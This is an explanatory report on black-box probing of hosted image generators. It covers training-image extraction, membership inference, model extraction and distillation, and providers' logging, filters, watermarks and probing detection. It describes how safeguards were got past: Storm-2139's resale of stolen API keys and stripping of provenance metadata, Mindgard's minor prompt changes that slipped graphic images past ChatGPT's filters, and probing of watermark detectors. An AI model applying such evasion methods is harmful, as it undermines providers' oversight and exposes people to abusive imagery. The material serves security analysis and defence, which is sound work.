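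The researchers needed only the model's outputs to find the repeated pictures, but they needed the training data to confirm that these were copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from a training picture was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 changes it by about 0.02. They confirmed 94 copies this way. They reported a total of 109 after also checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye, although the paper says this check added 13, which would make 107.

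The search found one confirmed training picture per 3,700 prompts, or per 1.9 million generated pictures. At OpenAI's price of about 2.5 cents per picture, the same search on a hosted model would cost about $4.4 million, or $47,000 per training picture found. Someone who already suspected a particular caption could test it by generating 500 pictures for $12.50.

These figures do not measure how much of its training data Stable Diffusion had memorised. The researchers searched where they expected to find copies, and most of the pictures they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The method would also have missed any picture the model reproduced fewer than 10 times in 500 attempts. Of the copies found, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

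The researchers also tested Imagen, which Google had not yet released, and recovered 23 pictures from the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. They concluded that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion search used 350,000 prompts, including many for pictures with fewer duplicates. Their tests of unusual pictures are better evidence. They tried the 500 training pictures that differed most from the rest of Imagen's data and recovered three, each of which had appeared only once. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion. Removing duplicates would therefore not have protected all of Imagen's training pictures.

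Someone testing a hosted model from outside can count near-identical pictures but usually cannot search the training data to confirm that the model memorized an image. Pictures might also repeat because the service reuses partly finished ones from a cache, or because the model draws every prompt with little variety. The tester could check for both by sending similar prompts that do not correspond to any particular picture. A close match with a photograph published before the model's training would be much stronger evidence of memorization, since a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a real photograph's details by chance.

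### Later findings and defences

Copies of parts of a picture can be harder to detect than copies of a whole picture. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, found that Stable Diffusion sometimes combined foreground and background objects from different training pictures. Some of these objects matched the originals in content but not pixel by pixel, so a pixel-based distance could have missed them.

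Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures with far less computation, including some from a hosted model, Midjourney v4. He also described "template verbatims", where a model reproduces most of a training picture but changes part of it. Newer systems still produced these, even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data. For example, a shop might show the same photograph of a sofa in twenty colours. Software that removes only near-identical pictures could keep all twenty, and the model would still be trained on the same room and camera angle twenty times.

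No comparable count seems to exist for the hosted models of 2025 and 2026. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier searches relied on help such as known captions, access to the training data or very large-scale filtering. Customers of a hosted service normally have neither the captions nor the data, and filtering millions of pictures would be expensive. The lack of published copies from current models is therefore only weak evidence that they memorise less.

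*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) says that extraction can reveal only what a model has memorised, and may not reveal all of it. A successful search therefore shows that the model memorised something, but a failed search doesn't rule out memorisation.

This distinction matters in court. In *Privacy, copyright and generative models*, Carlini (2025) writes that lawyers cite his papers as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they do not. This worries him because he wrote the papers about privacy and security. He gives the example of a hospital that releases a model trained on patients' records. If an attacker recovered one patient's medical information from the model, it would matter a great deal to that patient, even if the model had memorised almost nothing else.

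Developers can try to prevent memorisation during training. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, discusses three measures that Carlini and colleagues proposed:

- Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, though the Imagen and Midjourney results show that some copying can remain.
- Differentially private training limits how much any one picture can affect the weights, usually by adding random noise to each update. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that it reduced leakage but made the models much less useful.
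- Developers can add artificial test pictures, called canaries, to the training data and check whether the model reveals them. According to the survey, this may underestimate the leakage from models that leak relatively little.

Another approach is to intervene while the model generates an image. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) argues that developers can at best guess in advance which examples a model will memorise. Its method steers generation away from the memorised image. Steering too hard can make the result incoherent or irrelevant to the prompt, so the method also includes an adjustment to preserve image quality.

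A hosted service could also compare each generated image with an index of its training data and block close matches. Rewriting prompts may help too, because it makes an exact training caption less likely to reach the model.

### Testing whether a model learned from a particular picture

Photographers may want to know whether a model learned from their work even if it never reproduces it. Membership inference tests whether a particular picture, here called a member, was in the training data. The tester calculates a score for the picture and classifies it as a member if the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe the errors:

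true positive rate = members classified as members / all members

false positive rate = non-members classified as members / all non-members

Random guessing gives equal true and false positive rates. A looser threshold raises both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect test.

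The most direct score is the model's loss on the picture. To measure it, a tester adds known noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise, and calculates the prediction's error. Repeating this with several noise samples makes the measurement more precise.

Customers of a text-to-image service cannot measure the model's loss on a picture, so they can only describe the picture and judge how similar the outputs are to it. The result depends on the description, the seed, any prompt rewriting and the measure of similarity. Most training pictures affect a model so little that none of a few dozen outputs will look much like them.

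Even the loss can be a misleading sign of whether a model trained on an image. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026), which assumes grey-box access to the model's noise predictions, notes that diffusion models also remove noise accurately from pictures they have never seen. For example, a photograph of a clear blue sky would probably have a low error whether or not the model had trained on it.

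Carlini and colleagues allowed for these differences by training 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. For each photograph, they could compare the usual error of the models trained on it with that of the others. Their test identified 71% of the training photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It worked best with a moderate amount of noise, because the prediction was easy for any picture with too little noise and hard for any picture with too much. Outsiders could not train such comparison models for a large hosted model, since they would need its training data and a very large budget.

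Results on small models also exaggerate what these tests can do. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* reported true positive rates of 100% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, using models trained on faces and medical images. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, point out that many experiments trained models on the same pictures hundreds of times, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on roughly 600 million pictures about once each. Repeated training lowers a model's error on its training pictures, which makes them easier to identify. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the true positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the models' picture quality improved during training.

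Liang and You found another weakness in some studies' test data, where members and non-members came from different collections. In two such cases, a simple classifier using only the pictures' CLIP embeddings, and not the model under test, correctly identified 88% to 95% of members and 82% to 96% of non-members. When Liang and You used better-matched groups and models trained on each picture only once, existing methods performed much worse. They concluded that membership inference was not yet a reliable way to detect unauthorised use of pictures.

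### A recent black-box test and its data

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, tried to overcome these problems without access to the loss. They reasoned that if a model had learned a picture together with its caption, it would still generate something similar after small changes to the caption. For a picture the model had not learned, the same changes should make the results vary more.

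The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to rewrite each caption in three ways, changing the wording, the artistic style or the subject. The image model generated ten pictures from each rewritten caption. Software compared these with the picture being tested, using embeddings of the images and of automatically written descriptions of them. It then averaged the highest similarities and subtracted the corresponding score for the original caption. The test therefore needs at least 30 generated pictures for each picture it examines, plus those for the original caption.

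The new method's AUC was about 66% on Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. Its true positive rate was between 13.7% and 16.7% at false positive rates of up to 5%, compared with 11.7% to 14.4% for the best competing method, which was also black-box. On Infinity, an autoregressive image model, the new method's AUC was 58.7%.

The 15.8% true positive rate for version 1.4 is too low to prove much about a single picture. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 photographs and the model trained on 100 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test would correctly flag about 16 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 3% of the flagged photographs would be training images.

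Testing a whole collection is more promising. With sets of 30 pictures, Qi and colleagues report an AUC above 95%. This is plausible if the pictures' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution. The AUC for a set of L pictures is then

AUC(L) = Φ(√L · Φ⁻¹(AUC(1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 66% for one picture gives almost 99% for 30.

But the effect of an irrelevant difference between members and non-members grows in the same way. A difference that gives an AUC of only 55% for one picture would give about 75% for a set of 30. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

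Critics had already shown that captions alone could help separate members from non-members in the data for the three older versions of Stable Diffusion. The data came from LAION-mi, a test collection whose creators had tried to match the two groups but had machine-translated the non-members' captions from other languages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a classifier that used only words and characters more common in one group's captions than in the other's. It identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published method that used an image model.

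In defense of their data, Qi and colleagues report that a classifier using CLIP embeddings separated the groups in LAION-mi with 53.3% accuracy, close to guessing. This is some evidence that the groups are similar on average, but Das and colleagues had argued that such groups can still differ in a few unusual cases. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate depends on those cases. A caption-only classifier run on the same examples would be a more relevant check, since the new method starts from the captions.

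The data for newer models raise stronger doubts. Qi and colleagues took supposed members from LAION-2B, a large web collection, and non-members from pictures posted on Flickr since January 2025. Their classifier was right only 51.8% of the time on this set. But an older method, SecMIA, scored an AUC of 34.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its answers would give 65.3%, almost as high as the new method's 66.9%. Training on a picture should not make a model worse at removing noise from it, so SecMIA's score probably reflects some other difference between the web pictures and the recent Flickr ones, and the new method's score may too.

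Qi and colleagues also used this collection to test DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and report that their method outperformed an earlier black-box one. But these companies have not published their training data, so outsiders could not check whether it included the LAION pictures. The results show that the method could partly separate two groups of pictures, but not that it had detected what these models trained on.

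### Copying a small model by solving equations

Model extraction means using a hosted model's answers to build a model that imitates it. For a simple classifier, the copy can be exact. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which turns a list of input numbers into a probability. With two inputs, the model is

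p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

where w₁, w₂ and b are unknown parameters. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The right-hand side is linear in the unknowns, so each returned probability provides one linear equation. Three queries are enough to find all three parameters:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
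| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The solution is b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. Any three points that are not on one line would work. If they were on one line, one equation would follow from the other two. A model with d inputs has d + 1 parameters and needs d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a series of these models with an average of 41 queries each. An attack would have cost less than ten US cents at the prices Google then charged.

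Rounding makes the copy less exact. If the service returned 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, the same calculation would give b = −0.85, w₁ = 1.69 and w₂ = 0.44. These parameters are noticeably wrong, but the decision boundary hardly moves, still crossing the x₁ axis at 0.5 and crossing the x₂ axis at 1.92 instead of 2. Some of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when a service returned only decisions.

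They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations were not linear, so they trained a second network to give the same probabilities. After 11,125 queries, the two networks agreed on 99.96% of test examples. The copy may still have had different weights, because reordering the 20 units in the network's middle layer, along with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged. There are more than two billion billion possible orders, and no number of queries can show which one the original uses.

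A close copy of a model can reveal the original's training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing them directly from the hosted model would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### Why this does not work for image generators

Each picture contains about 3.1 million colour values, so roughly 640 pictures would supply one value for each weight in an image generator with 2 billion weights. That would be enough to solve for the weights if the equations were linear and complete.

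In practice, outsiders cannot write the equations linking a model's weights to its pictures, because the model's design is secret. Each picture also starts from random noise that the service does not disclose, so every query adds new unknowns. A diffusion model applies its network repeatedly, which makes the equations too nonlinear for any known method to solve at this scale. An autoregressive model's token probabilities would reveal a lot, but an image service normally returns only the finished picture. Rounding, compression and watermarks also alter the picture's colour values slightly.

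### Training on a hosted model's pictures

Developers can imitate a hosted model by training their own model on its outputs, a method called distillation. They collect prompts and the resulting pictures, then train an existing open model to produce similar pictures from the same prompts.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) published 91,000 examples for this purpose in *ShareGPT-4o-Image*. About 45,000 pair a prompt with a picture, and the other 46,000 each consist of a picture, an editing instruction and the edited result. For many of the prompts, the researchers chose attributes such as an object, a background and a style, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combine them into a description. GPT-4o then generated the picture. They defined 14 kinds of editing task.

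The paper says that GPT-4o made all 91,000 output pictures. But it also says that Gemini wrote some of the prompts by describing existing pictures, and that the resulting pairs contained the original picture. Some of the examples may therefore show how Gemini describes other people's pictures, not how GPT-4o draws.

Chen and colleagues used the data to train Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model with 7 billion weights, and called the result Janus-4o. Training took six hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The pictures would have cost about $2,300 if GPT-4o had made all of them at 2.5 cents each, a price from OpenAI's later documentation.

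| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (objects, colours and positions) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 84.12 | 85.71 |
| ImgEdit-Bench (editing) | Could not edit pictures | 3.26 |

The improvements in drawing were modest and uneven. On GenEval, the score for giving each object the right colour rose from 0.58 to 0.70, but the score for position hardly changed and the score for simple colours fell slightly. The gain in editing was larger. Janus-Pro could not edit pictures at all, while Janus-4o scored slightly higher than the best open competitors in the comparison, which scored 3.17 and had each trained on at least a million examples.

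One human evaluator preferred Janus-4o's pictures for 27 of 52 prompts and Janus-Pro's for 11, with 14 ties. The result may partly reflect that evaluator's personal taste.

These results show that Janus-Pro improved, but not how closely it came to resemble GPT-4o, because the benchmark comparisons do not include GPT-4o. They also do not show how much of the improvement depended on using GPT-4o's pictures, since training on 91,000 good examples from another source might have helped as much. Testing this would be especially useful for editing, because Janus-Pro could not edit images before this training and any suitable examples might have taught it to.

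Other researchers have built collections around particular skills. *OpenGPT-4o-Image* (2025) describes a data set with 13,000 examples of artistic and photographic styles, 6,000 of complex instructions and 3,000 of text in pictures. Half of the complex instructions concern cause and effect. A developer with a weak model can choose examples of the tasks it does badly, without trying to copy everything the hosted model can do.

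Janus-4o imitates some of GPT-4o's behaviour but contains none of its weights. Chen and colleagues made it by converting GPT-4o's pictures into Janus-Pro's image tokens and training Janus-Pro to predict them. They did not need to know whether GPT-4o used diffusion, autoregression or both, and could not find out from the finished model. For prompts unlike the 91,000 training examples, Janus-4o probably relies more on what Janus-Pro had already learned. It also provides no way to recover GPT-4o's training pictures, except any that GPT-4o reproduced in those examples.

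### Whether providers should restrict it

By early 2025, OpenAI's terms of use and Google's terms for its Gemini API barred customers from using the services to develop competing models. OpenAI's rule explicitly covered the use of its outputs. It is debatable whether a free research model such as Janus-4o competes with a commercial service. The terms bind the provider's customers, so they may not apply to someone who only downloads a published data set.

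Technical measures have similar limits. Tramèr and colleagues considered having classifier services withhold their probabilities, but an image service has to return the picture its customer has paid for. Providers can limit the rate of requests and look for bulk querying, and watermarks such as SynthID could help them recognise their pictures in a published collection. But once others have copied the collection, they can train on it without sending the provider any requests.

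The main argument for restrictions is that training a leading model costs far more than buying thousands of examples of its work, and companies may invest less if competitors can quickly copy the results. Another argument is safety, since anyone who downloads an imitation with published weights can run it without the hosted service's filters. Both arguments depend on how good the imitation is, and Janus-4o's small gains in drawing suggest that 91,000 examples are far too few to copy a model fully.

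Opponents of restrictions on learning from a model's outputs can point out that image models themselves learned from other people's pictures. Liang and You note that copyright owners have sued developers for training on their work without permission. A company that defends such training as legitimate learning is in an awkward position if it objects to others learning from its outputs. The cases differ because the company's customers agreed to its terms, whereas many of the people whose pictures it used made no agreement. Restrictions also make it harder for researchers to build open models that they can study in full.

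A ban on training competing products is easier to justify than a strict limit on the number of pictures anyone may collect. The auditor in Yao and Juarez's identity test would collect 110,000 pictures from the approved model, which is more than the entire ShareGPT-4o-Image data set contains, so a limit low enough to prevent someone from collecting that data set would also prevent the audit.

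## What the provider can and cannot observe

A limit on how many pictures one customer may collect works only if the provider can tell which requests come from that customer. Providers see far more than their users do, since every prompt, upload and picture passes through their servers. But they record requests and accounts, and to investigate misuse they usually need to know who made the requests and why.

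### What the records contain

Microsoft has described its monitoring in unusual detail because it had to explain the system to a court. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February 2025, is part of a lawsuit over misuse of OpenAI's models on Azure. The table combines the complaint's account with what OpenAI has published about its image filters. The entries on timing and network data apply to almost any web service.

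| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, original and rewritten | What the user asked for, and how the wording changed between attempts | Why the user wanted the picture |
| Uploaded images | What the user wants to alter or imitate | Whether the people shown agreed |
| Blocked outputs | What the model made before the image filter stopped it | Whether the user wanted that result |
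| Filter scores | How often and how severely an account seems to break the rules | Violations that the filter missed |
| Timing | Request rate, hours of activity, signs of automation | Whether a program serves one person or thousands |
| Account data | The name, location and contact details that the customer gave | Who is using the account now |
| Payment data | Who pays | Who makes the pictures |
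| Network data | The address of the machine that connected | Who is behind a proxy or an app's server |

The provider knows more about blocked outputs than anyone probing its filters, because it has the image, the filter's score and the prompt, while the user receives only a refusal.

Microsoft's abuse monitoring starts with classifiers that grade prompts and outputs by type of harm and severity. Other software then looks for patterns, such as how often a customer's requests contain harmful content. Authorised employees may review what these systems flag. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

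OpenAI also reviews some activity after it happens. It uses the image monitor's findings in a wider review by software and people, and suspends some accounts that show continuing misuse. Before OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, a bioweapons expert judged that a few of the model's test pictures were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances, so OpenAI adopted a stricter policy on biological content.

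All of this depends on the image being flagged. If the filters miss a harmful picture, it may sit in the log without anyone knowing that it breaks the rules. In OpenAI's April 2026 test, 27 violating images escaped both layers of filtering, and OpenAI could count them only because a separate grader had judged every image ten times. Checking all ordinary traffic that thoroughly would be expensive, and random checks find rare violations slowly. If one in 10,000 delivered pictures broke the rules unnoticed, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

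### How long the records last

According to the complaint, Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. It separated the data by customer and kept it in the region where the customer used the service. Human reviewers could open only material that the monitoring system had flagged, so they could not have run the random checks just described.

A company with confidential or legally regulated data, and a use that seemed unlikely to cause harm, could apply to Microsoft to switch off abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approved, it stored none of the company's prompts or outputs. Loosening the content filters required a separate approval, so the company could still have requests refused even though its data wasn't stored.

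These terms come from one company and may have changed since February 2025, but they show how short retention limits what a provider can observe. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days cannot compare today's requests with a series that ended two months ago, unless it has kept summaries or flagged items for longer. If someone stole an exempt customer's API key, Microsoft would have no stored prompts or pictures from which to reconstruct what the thief had done.

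### What the records leave open

Even a complete record may not reveal a user's purpose. A nursing teacher, a make-up artist and a harasser could all ask for a realistic picture of the same injury. An illustrator who changes one word at a time to improve a picture produces much the same log as a tester comparing pairs of prompts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models, where requests that look harmless one at a time can serve a harmful purpose together.

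The provider also can't be sure how many people an account represents. Designers at a studio may share one login, and one person may have several accounts. A shared payment card or network address suggests a link between accounts, but thousands of students at a university may use the same network address. Comparing queries can reveal other links, though two people may send similar prompts because they copied them from the same website.

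Abuse is harder to detect when it comes through an app or reseller, because many users share one account. Suppose an app has 50,000 honest users who each request 20 pictures a month, and the provider's filter wrongly flags 1% of these requests. The app's account then receives 10,000 false flags a month. One abusive user who adds another 200 flags raises the total by only 2%. OpenAI's optional safety identifier would let OpenAI count flags for each end user, but only if the app's developer supplies the identifier honestly.

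The provider can't see failed attempts that a person makes with an open model on a private computer. The results won't always carry over to the hosted service, because it has a different model and different filters. But the provider may see only a few requests from someone who has already made hundreds elsewhere.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft sued over the misuse of its customers' accounts by a group it calls Storm-2139. The lawsuit shows how much a provider can learn about such misuse from its own systems. The details below are Microsoft's account, not a court's findings.

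In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited pictures. An investigation found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The account records therefore identified the theft victims, not the people making the pictures. Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says that the group behind the scheme resold access to others, who often made sexual images of celebrities.

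The only warning sign Microsoft mentions in its complaint is prohibited content. Microsoft doesn't say whether it found that content through the filters, a pattern of flags or a customer's report. A thief who made only harmless pictures would have been harder to notice. The complaint lists three unnamed people who allegedly gained access but did not appear to have made anything that broke the rules. Microsoft described them as newly discovered in February 2025, seven months after it first noticed the thefts.

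Microsoft could stop the known misuse without knowing who was responsible. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access once it discovered the misuse, and added new safeguards. Identifying the people took much longer. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft could not yet name the ten people it sued when it filed its original complaint on 19 December 2024.

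A court order then allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group used. Masada writes that the seizure would help the company gather evidence about the individuals and how they made money. When the court made the filings public in January, people discussed the case on channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and some tried to identify the unnamed defendants. One anonymous post gave a member's alleged real first name, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. The sender of one email claimed that a service built on stolen keys had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence for the figure because the sender may have been a rival.

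The amended complaint named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft credits several of the identifications to "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence in a lawsuit). It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Microsoft traced the operation using public information and tools that establish where content came from, and later referred the case to the authorities.

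How the group got the keys is less clear. The complaint says the precise method is unknown, but the blog post says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. Some keys may have come from public websites and others from elsewhere. Microsoft could not determine this from its image logs, because the thefts happened outside the image service.

Storing prompts for longer would probably not have revealed the defendants' names either, but it might have shown how long the misuse had been going on. With a 30-day limit, the prompts still stored in late July would have gone back only to late June.

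### The Mindgard disclosure

In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft discovered the prohibited pictures itself. In May 2026, by contrast, an outside company, the British security firm Mindgard, told OpenAI that it had found a way to make ChatGPT produce graphic and sexualised images that its filters did not stop. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard first received an automated message. Mindgard's researchers believe that OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but say they could get around the restriction with minor changes.

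The BBC then examined some of the pictures. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's 18 June report, OpenAI said after the BBC contacted it that it had acted to stop such responses. Malwarebytes writes that OpenAI had apparently still not responded to Mindgard's own report when Mindgard published its findings on 22 June. This is consistent with the automated message if Mindgard had received an acknowledgement but no reply from a person.

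OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". It also said it used several layers of protection, combined automated checks with human review, and was continuing to monitor the problem. If the researchers are right about the earlier attempt to block the prompt, OpenAI had begun to act before the BBC contacted it.

Mindgard said the fix was narrow. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports the company's claim that small changes could still produce disturbing pictures. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* includes a redacted image that, according to its caption, Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. The image is evidence that a gap remained, but without the number of attempts before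 and after the fix, it doesn't show how much rarer OpenAI had made such pictures.

OpenAI had reason to avoid a very broad block because its rules allow some gore in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. Mindgard specialises in finding such weaknesses and benefits from publicity, but the BBC's review makes it unlikely that the company exaggerated what the pictures showed.

OpenAI's filters had both the prompts and the finished pictures, so a lack of data did not cause the failure. The input and output checks both let the pictures through. OpenAI may have noticed similar pictures before May, and its word "trend" could mean that it had seen other people use the prompt, but only its internal records could confirm this. The reports describe ChatGPT in May and June 2026, and OpenAI may have changed its filters since then.

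### Recognising a picture after download

Once a user downloads a picture, the provider normally cannot see where it goes. Signed metadata and watermarks let the provider recognise it if it turns up again. C2PA metadata is cryptographically signed so that software can detect changes to it. The images in the Storm-2139 case originally contained metadata identifying Microsoft's service, but Microsoft alleges that the group's software could remove it. Ordinary editing and uploading can also remove metadata by accident.

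A watermark in the picture itself is harder to lose. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system that Google DeepMind had by then used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder f, makes small changes to a finished picture x. Another, the decoder g, looks for those changes. The developers train them so that, as often as possible,

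g(T(f(x))) = +1 and g(T(x)) = −1, with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where +1 means "watermarked", −1 means "not watermarked", T is an ordinary alteration such as cropping or compression, and d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked picture. A larger ε makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same system with any image model.

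Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version available to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 types of alteration. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of watermarked pictures after alterations of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The best competing method detected 90.62% and 83.37%. These are the developers' own results, and the tests covered everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark.

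A false positive rate of 0.1% is still high for a detector that checks much of the web. Among a billion unmarked pictures, it would wrongly identify about a million as watermarked. A provider can choose a stricter threshold by comparing a picture's detection score with those of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures with at least as high a score) / (n + 1).

With 9,999 comparison pictures, p can never fall below 1 in 10,000. The provider needs at least 999,999 to support a false positive rate of 1 in a million. Gowal and colleagues also calculate a p-value for the opposite hypothesis, that the picture is watermarked, which lets the system return "uncertain".

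The watermark can also contain a message, called a payload, which could identify a model, a partner company or a customer. SynthID-O's payload has 136 bits. After alterations of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of individual bits correctly. If errors were independent and equally likely for every bit, it would read the entire payload correctly only 57% of the time, since 0.9959¹³⁶ ≈ 0.57. The true figure would be higher if errors cluster in badly damaged pictures, as they probably do. A provider can also use some of the bits to correct errors in the others. But even a correctly read customer number identifies only an account, so for Storm-2139's pictures it would have led to the companies whose keys had been stolen.

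The provider learns nothing from a watermark until someone runs the detector on the image. A positive result shows that the provider's model made the image, but not who posted it or why. A negative result shows even less, because the image may come from another company's model or a camera, or someone may have removed the watermark. The provider may also leave some images unmarked, such as those with almost uniform colour, where a watermark is hard to hide.

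Providers can supplement watermarks with fingerprinting. They store an embedding of every generated picture and compare any picture found later with the collection. Gowal and colleagues note that false matches increase as the collection grows. If an unrelated picture had a one in ten billion chance of matching any given entry, a search of ten billion entries would produce at least one false match 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a search of 100 million. This is one reason to delete old fingerprints, but the provider can then no longer use them to confirm that it made an older picture.

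### The detector as a second black box

A public watermark detector lets users probe its decision boundary by submitting a picture, altering it slightly, and checking whether the result changes. They could learn from this how to remove a watermark or add a false one. Adding a false watermark may do more harm than removing a real one, because it could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated or make a company appear responsible for an incriminating picture that its model never produced.

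As with content filters, how much a user can learn depends on the form of the answer. SynthID-O's full payload could reveal up to 136 bits per query, far more than a decision alone. Query limits also help. At 100 queries a day, the roughly 31 million queries estimated earlier for mapping a linear boundary through all of a picture's colour values would take some 850 years. But an attacker who only wants one altered picture to pass doesn't need the whole boundary, and may spread queries over accounts that the provider cannot link.

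In October 2025, Google's verification service for SynthID-Image was open only to trusted testers. Gowal and colleagues explain that internal use leaves a system least exposed to attack, because the company controls the models, the secret keys, the number of queries, and access to pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked images. Giving outside companies the encoder or decoder makes attacks easier, and publishing either makes them easier still. An open version could also help an attacker imitate a similar private one. The researchers say they aim to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, since they consider perfect security impossible.

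Google can update the decoder when it learns of an attack, but not the watermarks in pictures that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in the encoder can persist for as long as those pictures circulate.

Restricting the detector also has disadvantages. A journalist with a suspicious picture, or a person shown in one, may be unable to check it, and independent researchers can't verify the published detection rates. Gowal and colleagues themselves want companies and governments to give the public information about where pictures come from, and they suggest cryptographic signatures as a possible basis for public detection. In the meantime, a service that returned only "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and limited the number of queries per user, would meet most people's needs while revealing little per query.

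### The privacy case against fuller logging

Providers could investigate misuse more easily if they stored every picture for years and checked every user's identity, but most of the people in those records would have done nothing wrong. Their prompts and uploads can reveal an illness, a sexual interest, a political opinion or an unreleased product. A hacker could steal the records, and a court could order the provider to hand them over. People may also avoid legitimate but sensitive subjects if they expect the provider to keep what they write.

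Even when human reviewers can see only flagged requests, most of those requests can be ones that break no rules. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests break the rules, and a filter catches 96 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers then have access to 1,095 requests, of which 999, or 91%, break no rules.

Microsoft states in its complaint that people who review customer data must be authorised employees, use secure workstations and get a manager's approval. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. The option to switch off monitoring is meant for customers who do not want Microsoft to process their data in this way, or are not legally allowed to let it.

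These controls make it harder for employees to misuse the records, but a court can still demand any that haven't been deleted. This is the main argument for a retention limit such as 30 days. Providers can reply that some abuse becomes visible only over a longer period. One compromise is to delete ordinary requests quickly and keep those a reviewer has confirmed as abuse, so that mistaken flags don't become long-term records about innocent people.

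## How providers detect and slow probing

A single request seldom looks like probing, but a series of requests that differ only slightly may. Providers can look for such series with stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. They can also make probing slower or harder, for instance with rate limits and identity checks. These measures affect honest users too, and because honest users vastly outnumber probers, even an accurate detector can flag more honest users than probers.

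### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A stateful detector reduces each query to an embedding or a fingerprint, which is a short set of codes calculated from the query's content. It then searches earlier queries for similar ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the provider acts, for example by rejecting the query or closing the account.

Much of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. With black-box access, this usually takes thousands of near-identical queries, because the attacker has to find the decision boundary and then move along it.

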